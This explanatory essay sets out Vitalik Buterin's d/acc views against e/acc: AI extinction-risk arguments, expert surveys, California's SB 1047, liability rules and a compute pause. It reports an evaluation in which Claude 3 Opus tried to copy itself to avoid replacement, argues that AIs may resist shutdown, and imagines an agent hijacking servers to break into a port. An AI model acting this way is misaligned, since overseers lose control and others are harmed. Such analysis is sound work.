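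Another option is to control who gets a technology first. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes giving defenders better access to AI security tools than everyone else. A developer could, for instance, let the maintainers of widely used software search for flaws for three months before it sells the same tool to the public. In the zero-day model, this would raise D without raising A. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and that gives power to the kind of central authority Buterin wants to avoid. His preferences for defense and decentralization can therefore conflict.

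Defending against one threat can also make another worse. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there is no single balance to improve, because each pair of rivals and each kind of attack has its own. In its example, a country seals its borders against a neighbor's army. Another neighbor has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The sealed border removes that fear, leaving the country in more danger than before.

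A secret vaccine could have the same effect, since a government that had protected its own population would have less to fear from releasing a virus. Buterin's approach partly avoids this, because Balvi, a fund he supports, requires the projects it pays for to be open source, so no country would have exclusive access to a vaccine they developed.

### The dispute over military technology

Buterin is especially uneasy about accelerationists' enthusiasm for weapons. In his manifesto, Andreessen calls a technologically strong America a force for good in a dangerous world. Buterin accepts that this was easy to agree with in 2023, when American technology was helping Ukraine defend itself. But he thinks general enthusiasm for military technology requires believing that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He asks whether an e/acc supporter has to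 be an "America maximalist" who bets everything on one government's morals and success.

He returned to the subject in the 2024 interview, saying that a person might start working on weapons because of Ukraine and a year later find a completely different war in Gaza. He added that nobody knows how the weapons will be used five years after that.

Good historical examples support his point. In the 1970s, the United States sold F-14 fighters, among the most advanced in the world, to its ally the Shah of Iran. After the 1979 revolution, the planes belonged to a government that regarded America as its enemy.

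Even if America does not always behave well, accelerationists can argue that its rivals will develop weapons anyway and that the world would be worse if those rivals were stronger. Ukraine, for example, could not have defended itself without weapons that somebody had chosen to build. This is a reasonable case for some military research, but it depends on comparing particular countries and weapons, so it is also an argument about direction.

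Buterin's own position is less clear than his criticism. He counts missile shields as defensive, and admires how Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But the drones that sank those ships could also attack a port. His case is stronger for technology that helps civilians survive, such as local solar power and food production, because it threatens nobody. He notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.

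### Whether anyone can steer

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible. If he is right, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away forever. But the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, and engineers didn't finish building one of his designs until 1991, although Sandberg notes that 19th-century workshops could probably have made the parts.

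Sandberg gives examples of success and failure in controlling technology. In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, and the ban took effect in 1998. According to the Red Cross, it was the first time since 1868 that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. Governments have largely kept to the ban, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. The ban was relatively easy because few armies badly wanted the weapon.

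The American government had much less success with encryption. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption because it worried about criminals and foreign governments. But code is easy to copy. The programmer Phil Zimmermann published the source code of his encryption program as a printed book, which people could legally send abroad. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

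This failure should also worry Buterin because it involved encryption, one of his favorite defensive technologies, which now protects nearly every online payment. The government tried to steer its development and chose the wrong direction, much as accelerationists would have predicted.

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. He finds no ban that was completely effective, so he thinks speeding up protective technologies deserves more attention than it gets. Most of what Buterin proposes is also speeding up such technologies, and the history of solar power suggests that this approach has a better record than bans. A mistaken subsidy for air filters wastes some money, which is less harmful than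 leaving people exposed by mistakenly banning encryption.

It is less clear whether people would keep choosing defensive projects. Buterin relies heavily on a culture of selective building, which would have to long outlast its present supporters, even when an engineer could earn ten times as much by working on something dangerous. Markets have lasted for centuries partly because people gain by taking part in them, but a habit of turning down profitable work lacks that incentive unless governments or donors also change which work is profitable.

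China had such a culture more than 2,000 years ago. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught threatened cities to build better fortifications. According to the 2024 interview, their work reduced the toll of invasion until siege weapons improved enough to overcome the walls. The school lasted for about two centuries and faded away after the state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC.

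## November 2023 to 2024: whether AI could take over

In 2023, Buterin put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly terrible at about 10 percent. By the time he spoke to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2024, he had lowered it to 8 or 9 percent because AI seemed to have improved less over the past year than in the year before that. He suggested that the big jump in spending on training might have been a one-off. That September, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and progress sped up again.

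Wiblin's own estimate was also around 10 percent, which he called almost the most inconvenient number possible because it is hard to know what to do at that level of risk. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, he would want AI quickly for its benefits, and if it were 1 in 2, racing ahead would be crazy.

### Buterin's argument that AI could end humanity

Accelerationists usually compare AI to inventions such as the printing press, the telephone and the airplane. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin agrees that the pessimists were wrong about those inventions, but he thinks AI may belong to a much smaller group of events in which something new surpassed what came before. His examples include humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells and perhaps machines surpassing human muscle in the Industrial Revolution.

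The comparison shows that the history of ordinary inventions may be a poor guide to AI, but it doesn't show that AI will be dangerous. Buterin told Wiblin that AI has so far "absolutely been a tool", but that people keep naming things they say only humans can do, and AI keeps learning to do them. Gorillas survive only where people let them, but bacteria are thriving, so the older form of life doesn't always lose to the newer one.

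Andreessen, who considers killer AI a category error, would say that a machine has no reason to turn on anyone. Buterin's answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps. An AI that has to cure cancer and one that has to maximize a company's profits would both do better with more computers and money, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Each therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid being stopped, even though nobody gave it those aims. Humans are an obstacle to both aims, because we use resources and might switch the AI off.

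Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once made the same argument in a blog post that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. He thought that an AI was more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them, and that it might wipe us out while pursuing another goal.

The argument works best for an AI that makes long-range plans toward an open-ended goal. An AI that has to book a flight by Friday would gain little from seizing a power station. Cooperating with people also helps an AI reach its goal while they can still stop it, but that reason to cooperate disappears once the AI is strong enough to defeat them.

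In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI systems, published evidence that AIs can reason this way. It told several models to pursue a goal above everything else, then let them find files suggesting that their developers planned to replace them. In some runs, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself to another computer. The test was a simulation, and the instructions encouraged single-mindedness, so it doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. But the result is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. In 2026, some AI agents broke into real computer systems.

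Buterin argues that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of protecting humans in a way that will hold up in situations the developers didn't expect. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI seemed to have learned to collect the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end.

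Accelerationists can fairly reply that today's chatbots understand kindness much better than that program understood coins. But developers can test an AI's behavior only in situations they can create, and they can't safely give it a real chance to take over.

Buterin thinks an AI takeover would be worse than a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which would probably leave some communities able to rebuild. A superintelligent AI could go after the survivors, and he suspects even a settlement on Mars would not be safe.

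He also calls all this a speculative hypothesis and warns against trusting stories with many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: developers build an AI far more capable than humans, its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody manages to stop it. Someone who gives each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

which is close to Buterin's estimate, although he didn't calculate it this way. With 20 percent for each step, the total is 0.8 percent. With 90 percent, it is 73 percent. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore end up very far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

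### Humans as pets, and a dictatorship without end

Buterin doesn't think survival would be enough. He asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks. People in the Culture are healthy and comfortable, and most choose to live for about 400 years. But Buterin sees them as pets, because AIs called Minds are in charge and even the human heroes are usually carrying out a Mind's plans.

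He doubts that humans could keep a superintelligent AI as a servant, as the crews do in *Star Trek*. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Most adults could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. Competition would also push humans aside, even if no AI tried to escape. A company whose managers insist on approving every decision will probably lose to a rival that lets its AI decide.

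Buterin also fears AI that obeys its owners perfectly. Rulers in the past could not watch everybody, and they needed thousands of people to carry out their orders. In 2023, OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar automation would let 500 people, or even five, control a country. He says the Russian authorities already let some protests go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them later at home. If robots also replaced soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the regime might last forever.

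The precautions against these dangers conflict. Putting the most powerful AI under one well-guarded authority might make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give that authority the means to rule as a dictator. Wiblin suspects this conflict explains much of the disagreement over AI. He grew up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government and can imagine accepting more central control to prevent a catastrophe. Buterin, who was born in Russia, takes both dangers seriously.

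In nine small online polls, Buterin asked whether people would rather let one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. The majority chose delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. People who answer Buterin's polls are not typical of the public, but the results suggest that many people who distrust central power would accept a delay in AI to avoid a monopoly.

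### What AI researchers expect

Buterin supports his case with AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). He writes that researchers in the survey saw, on average, a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI "will literally kill us all," but this summary is too strong.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give the probability of each of five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, and the mean was 14 percent.

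A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median, which is the middle answer. If five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 14 and 50 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 14 percent. In the survey, a quarter of the researchers answered zero, but nearly half answered 10 percent or more.

The upper end of Buterin's range comes from a question that 162 people answered about how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Their median answer was 10 percent. Another 149 people estimated the chance that AI advances would cause the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5 percent. The second probability includes the first and so can't be lower, which means that either the two small groups differed by chance or the more specific story sounded more convincing.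 Both questions included disempowerment as well as extinction, so neither measured the chance that AI kills everyone.

The survey also covered instrumental convergence, without using the term. It quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable enough AI will try to protect itself and acquire resources so it can complete its task, and that its goals may not match human values. About 82 percent of those who answered thought he had identified a problem that was at least moderately important.

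Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median answer to the broader extinction question was again 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

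Some experts object to these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Frightened researchers may also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent.

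This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't distort the median much, but it doesn't show that any of them can estimate the risk. The *FAQ* itself mentions an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the specialists. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within a year or two, so it is unclear how much their skill helps with a question about 2100.

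A team at University College London asked more than 4,200 researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent prioritized existential risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks and 9 percent saw more risks. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because a person can think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fraud. The London team valued the answers as evidence of researchers' concerns, not as predictions (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

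Many experts also know little about the arguments. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them.

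Later estimates depended heavily on who answered. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event gave a median estimate of around 50 percent. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of near or total extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

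The numbers became a public issue in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). A senior colleague put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). That November, Sandle described a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,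 2026).

These results refute the claim that nobody who understands AI takes extinction seriously, but they don't establish whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. Counting only people now alive, and assuming advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. That is about one seventieth of a 5 percent risk, or one seventh of a 0.5 percent risk. If the risk is 0.05 percent, even removing all of it would not be enough. The case for delay could therefore hold if the surveys overstate the risk tenfold, but not if they overstate it a hundredfold.

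### Polytheistic AI

Many accelerationists want safety to come from competition between AIs. In this arrangement, called polytheistic AI, every country, company and perhaps person would have a powerful AI, and no AI would be strong enough to defeat the rest. If one AI tried to seize a power grid, the others could help people defend it.

Buterin finds the idea of a balance among multiple AIs attractive. He told Wiblin that it is clearly better than one central AI, judging by everything people learned about politics before superintelligence. But he doubts the balance would last, because AIs that improve themselves might not stay close in capability.

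Suppose AI A starts with a capability of 1.0 and AI B with 1.1. If both grow by the same percentage each year, B will always be 10 percent ahead. But if an AI's growth rate is proportional to its capability, and A starts out growing at 100 percent a year, B's lead changes as follows.

| Years | A | B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
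| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

No real AI could keep this up for long, because it would run short of chips, electricity or experimental results. But B might need only a brief lead to take control. In Buterin's worst case, one AI suddenly leaps ahead by making and using a discovery before the others do, such as one that multiplies the available computing power by 100.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In the 2022 survey, 54 percent of respondents gave at least roughly even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about the same feedback loop for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Many in the field expect this loop to make AI more transformative than any earlier technology.

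Competition between companies has so far been encouraging for polytheism. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model roughly as good as the one OpenAI first showed four months earlier. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and learn from each other's products, so a leading company has trouble keeping its methods secret. This might change if AIs did most of the research inside one company, where outsiders couldn't see it.

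Buterin also points out that many markets are natural monopolies, where one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. City water pipes are the usual example. AI has a similar cost structure, because training a leading model is extremely expensive but serving one more customer is cheap.

Buterin has tried to prevent a monopoly himself. Several independent teams write the "client" programs that run on the computers maintaining Ethereum. If most of these computers use the same client, one bug could halt the network or corrupt its records. A client called Prysm once had a share of more than 70 percent, but this fell below 45 percent by late 2023 because Ethereum's supporters campaigned for people to switch. Buterin stresses that the market didn't do this automatically.

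This example could somewhat reassure accelerationists, since Ethereum's supporters succeeded through social pressure and no government forced anyone to switch. But changing clients is easy, because the programs are free and do the same job. A company asked to give up the best AI so that no single AI becomes too powerful would have to accept a worse tool for the good of society, and its competitors would have to agree to do the same.

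Even a stable balance between AIs might not protect humans. European empires kept one another in check for centuries, but this did little to protect the people they colonized. AIs could also gain more by cooperating with each other than by defending humans. If all the AIs treated humans well, Buterin thinks humans would still be their pets.

### What Verdon and Leahy conceded

In February 2024, the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* released a nearly three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Leahy spent much of it testing the limits of Verdon's enthusiasm for technology. He asked whether any technology should be banned, and the two discussed leaded gasoline, open-source designs for an F-16 fighter and a hypothetical way to destroy the universe.

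Verdon conceded that he ultimately values other things besides growth and the use of free energy, so he has a reason to ask, as Buterin does, whether a particular technology serves them. Leahy acknowledged that he and Verdon had similar ideas about how the world works.

Verdon did not resolve the problem that the hypothetical universe-destroying machine poses for e/acc. Anyone who would keep the machine's design secret accepts that some knowledge shouldn't spread freely, and must then explain why the same could never be true of any AI.

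Leahy struggled to answer Verdon's questions about power. He argued that every peaceful society limits competition (companies can't murder their rivals, for example) and that the state enforces those limits, by force if necessary. He is right, but citizens of a democracy can vote out the government that enforces them. Leahy did not have an equally good explanation of how a body strong enough to stop AI projects everywhere would remain accountable, and Buterin doesn't have one either.

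Each man accused the other of bait and switch, meaning defending a modest claim and then going back to a bolder one. For example, evidence that technology has been good for people doesn't establish that nobody should restrict any technology.

### Whether replacement would be a loss

Part of this dispute is about values, so another survey of experts wouldn't settle it. If Verdon and Buterin both became certain that machines would run the world by 2100 and that few humans would remain, Buterin would consider it a disaster. Verdon, who has no particular allegiance to biological minds, might consider it a success if the machines were conscious and civilization kept growing.

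Andreessen already agrees with Buterin that machines should serve people, so evidence about how AI behaves could bring their views closer without changing Andreessen's values.

Buterin calls humans "the brightest star" in the known universe and defends them by comparing them with the alternatives. People cheat and fight wars, he writes, but they also make an earnest effort to be good, whereas cats don't give up eating mice for moral reasons. He adds that the sun will make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years, and that only something like human technology could save it.

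This argument gives people a reason to protect beings that care about doing good, which might include a conscious and kind AI as well as humans. But nobody knows how to make sure that an AI successor would be conscious or kind, so even someone with Verdon's values should care a great deal about which machines take over. The people already alive also have interests of their own, and they would be no better off if the AIs that replaced them were happier.

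Wiblin doubted that life as a pet would be so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults he didn't fully understand kept him safe and let him play, and he could imagine living that way again. Buterin replied that many people would rather live a harsh life as a lion than a peaceful one as a sheep, and pointed to people who make $10 million and keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that plenty of others are happy with a quiet life and their families.

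Neither of them had polling to settle the matter. A contented child has loving parents and will eventually grow up, but humans in the care of AIs would depend permanently on the AIs' goodwill, with nobody to turn to if it ended.

### Merging with AI

Buterin's proposed solution is for humans to become part of the superintelligence. He would start with tools that keep a person involved throughout a task. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction and did the rest, but he prefers software that lets an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. He found that getting the exact image he wanted could take 20 rounds of corrections.

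The next step would be brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a machine. They could let people and computers exchange information in milliseconds instead of seconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically and eventually upload their minds to run on computers. Buterin sees uploading as the ultimate physical defense, because a person could keep backups.

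Buterin argues that this path could also make AI safer. If people give feedback at every stage of a decision, they have less reason to leave the planning to an AI whose values might differ from theirs. The path would also give engineers something to build. Buterin thinks that "you should just stop" is a poor message for people who love making things, and that e/acc appeals to them partly because it tells them they are already heroes.

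One of Wiblin's three doubts was that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, long before brain-computer interfaces are good enough. In January 2024, Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient, a man paralyzed from the shoulders down, who learned to move a cursor and play chess by thinking. The implant helped him greatly, but it was still very far from a merger with a superintelligence.

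Wiblin also doubted that the human part would be useful, arguing that nobody who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build an airplane around a bird. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while much of intelligence is dealing with other people, which evolution has prepared us for. He added that developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing and video, so in a sense they are already building the airplane around a bird. But a model that has learned from human writing doesn't need a human attached to it afterward, so this reply supports only a temporary role for people.

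The third problem was competition. If an AI works faster without a human partner, companies and armies will face pressure to drop the human. Buterin conceded that this competition might continue even among uploaded minds, with the survivors becoming less and less conscious. He said that in such a world he might leave on a spacecraft at 99 percent of the speed of light.

Brain-computer interfaces would also be dangerous, because a dictator could use them to read and change people's thoughts. Buterin therefore wants an open-source movement to lead their development, and asks whether anyone would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their mind. Publishing the code would let experts check it for hidden surveillance, but it wouldn't stop a government from requiring everyone to use a different device.

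Merging is probably better as a long-term hope than as protection against the first dangerous AIs. Buterin partly accepts this. He gives some probability to superintelligence arriving in five years, some to 50 and some to 500, and thinks people should prepare for all three. Interfaces might be ready in 50 years, but if superintelligence arrives in five, they will help only if somebody holds back independent AI in the meantime, and Wiblin doubted that anyone could enforce such a ban.

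## 2024 and 2025: what each side wanted from AI law

In his 2023 essay, Buterin asked people to be selective about AI but proposed no law to hold the dangerous kinds back. In 2024, a California bill led both sides to be more specific. Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned against the bill and later supported efforts in Washington to stop states from passing similar ones. In January 2025, Buterin proposed making people legally liable for the harm AI does. If liability wasn't enough, he wanted a way to turn off most of the world's AI hardware for a year or two.

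### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered an AI model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further for a particular purpose).

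The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by an AI acting with little supervision, if the same act by a human would have been a serious crime.

Developers had to

- protect the model from thieves, write a safety plan and make sure they could shut the model down, all before training it
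- test whether it could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state could also sue for damages.

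### Why a16z opposed the bill

Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, gave the firm's most basic objection in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law punishing people who misuse AI instead of those who build it. He compared the bill to blaming carmakers for every crash by a driver who had modified the car.

But a carmaker is liable if the brakes it installed don't work. Wiener made a similar distinction when he amended the bill on August 15. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a developer would be responsible only for harm that its own model had caused or materially enabled. Midha's approach also depends on there being a human culprit. It works if a criminal uses AI to write scam emails, but if an AI breaks into a power company unprompted, there is no malicious user to punish. Midha thought it "highly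 unlikely" that models would go rogue.

In a letter to Wiener that August, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would hurt startups. It said the bill would soon cover many more companies, because several startups the firm had funded had raised well over $100 million and the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. The firm compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls, which would have treated today's smartphones as supercomputers.

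This comparison leaves out the bill's $100 million cost threshold. A smartphone may outperform an old supercomputer, but it costs far less than that. As computing gets cheaper, a startup can do the same training for less and is more likely to stay below the threshold. The bill would still have covered more models over time, because leading companies keep spending more. But a company that can spend $100 million training one model can probably afford to test it.

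The firm had a better argument about perjury. An early version of the bill required executives to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and a16z expected lawyers to tell them to list every imaginable danger, which would make the statements useless. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) had already pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying, so nobody would go to jail for an honest mistake. He removed the penalty anyway, dropped a proposed regulator, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which protected small companies that modify others' models.

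a16z also called the bill unnecessary because making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. But criminal law mostly deters people who expect the police to catch them, and it does nothing to make an AI less helpful to the rest. Wiener added that the leading laboratories had already promised the White House to test their models. He wanted to make those promises binding in case new managers or stronger competition tempted companies to break them.

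### Buterin's verdict and the governor's veto

Buterin had praised the bill, according to a statement from its supporters in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. In *d/acc: one year later*, he rejected the charge that it threatened open source, because its thresholds excluded all but the most powerful models. He thought even Meta's Llama 3 model family, which anyone could download, was probably exempt. Meta had trained the largest version with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, less than half the bill's threshold.

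Open-source developers still had some reason to worry about the future. If the number of calculations grew 4.1-fold a year, a successor to that model would have crossed the limit in about eight months. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it would be harder for the developer of an open model to show reasonable care than for the developer of a closed one.

Buterin objected that SB 1047 was "overfitted to the present-day situation." In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best available and put the cost of its final training run, excluding earlier experiments, at about $6 million. OpenAI's new reasoning models also did more of their computing while answering questions, which a threshold based on training would not count. The bill let officials change the limit on calculations from 2027, but not the $100 million limit,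 so they could not have extended it to a $6 million model, however dangerous the model was.

a16z expected the thresholds to eventually cover too many models, while Buterin expected them to cover too few.

SB 1047 passed the California Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether an AI was being used for something risky. He agreed that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

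In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) described a16z's campaign as a "winning crusade". The firm got the veto it wanted, and Newsom shared its preference for regulating how people use AI. But Newsom's warning about smaller models was closer to Buterin's criticism, and could justify a broader law than the one he vetoed.

A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53. The California Senate described it as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown rule.

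### Who should pay when AI does harm

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that building defenses would be a fine plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that strong AI might be three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, they argued, governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin therefore asked which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

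He began with liability, which lets people sue whoever is responsible for harm. Liability depends on the damage, not on how much an AI cost to train, so new technology is less likely to make it obsolete. Libertarian-leaning economists often favor it for this reason.

Suppose a shipping company tells an AI agent to get its cargo unloaded quickly. The agent takes over a university's servers and uses them to break into a port's computers and change the schedule. The port's systems crash, and the port closes for a week. Buterin considers four parties who might have to pay.

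- **The user** is the shipping company. Buterin thinks this option creates the best incentives, because users decide how to use an AI. If they had to pay for its mistakes, they would want tools that keep responding to human instructions, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind". Developers would also have less reason to spy on customers or keep their code secret.
- **The deployer** is the business that runs the agent as a service. It is often richer and easier to find than the user. With open-source AI, there may be no deployer because people can run the model themselves, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed.
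- **The developer** is the laboratory that trained the model and has a lot of influence over how safe it is. Buterin likens liability here to a tax on control. People could still build things they don't control, but anyone who kept control would have to use some of it for the public's benefit.
- **The owner of hijacked equipment** is the university. Buterin thinks people have paid too little attention to this option, which would give everyone with important computers or biological equipment a strong reason to secure them.

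Making the university pay seems harsh, since it was also a victim. A small clinic could face ruin over an attack that no clinic could have stopped. A fairer rule would apply only to owners who neglected ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, and would still encourage the defenses Buterin wants.

Midha would presumably agree to hold a user liable for deliberately misusing the agent. But the shipping company didn't ask for a break-in, and he would exempt the developer, so the port might have nobody to sue.

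Bankruptcy limits what liability can do about enormous disasters, as in the example of the two AI products. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion

But if the developer is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only

$50 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 million

A safety measure that removed the danger for $200 million would be a bargain for society, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. Buterin acknowledges that some users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he looks to deployers and developers to pay, but even they couldn't cover the damage if the catastrophe were large enough.

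The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the AI in this example also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident first, a court could charge the developer $10 billion for that accident. That would raise the developer's expected cost by the full $1 billion, and the developer could afford to pay the damages. But courts would have to judge how close each accident came to disaster, and some disasters might happen without a smaller accident first.

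Liability would also do little to reduce the risk from militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. SB 1047, for example, excused developers from requirements that strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

### The compute pause capability

If Buterin became convinced that the world needed something stronger than liability, he would build a compute pause capability, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. He would use it only if AI close to superintelligence started doing things that risked a catastrophe.

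In one version of the plan, manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware. Once a week, the chip would check for digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop. Ordinary laptops and phones would not have the chip.

The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the three bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. Buterin thinks this would make it hard for armies to get exemptions. He would rather restrict everyone equally than follow the proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should win the AI race and then force China to accept limits.

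At the growth rate in a16z's letter, a 90 percent cut in computing power would set the size of the largest training runs back about 20 months, and a 99 percent cut would set it back more than three years. Buterin thinks even a one-year delay could be extremely valuable if people worked with wartime urgency to secure computers and prepare for engineered diseases.

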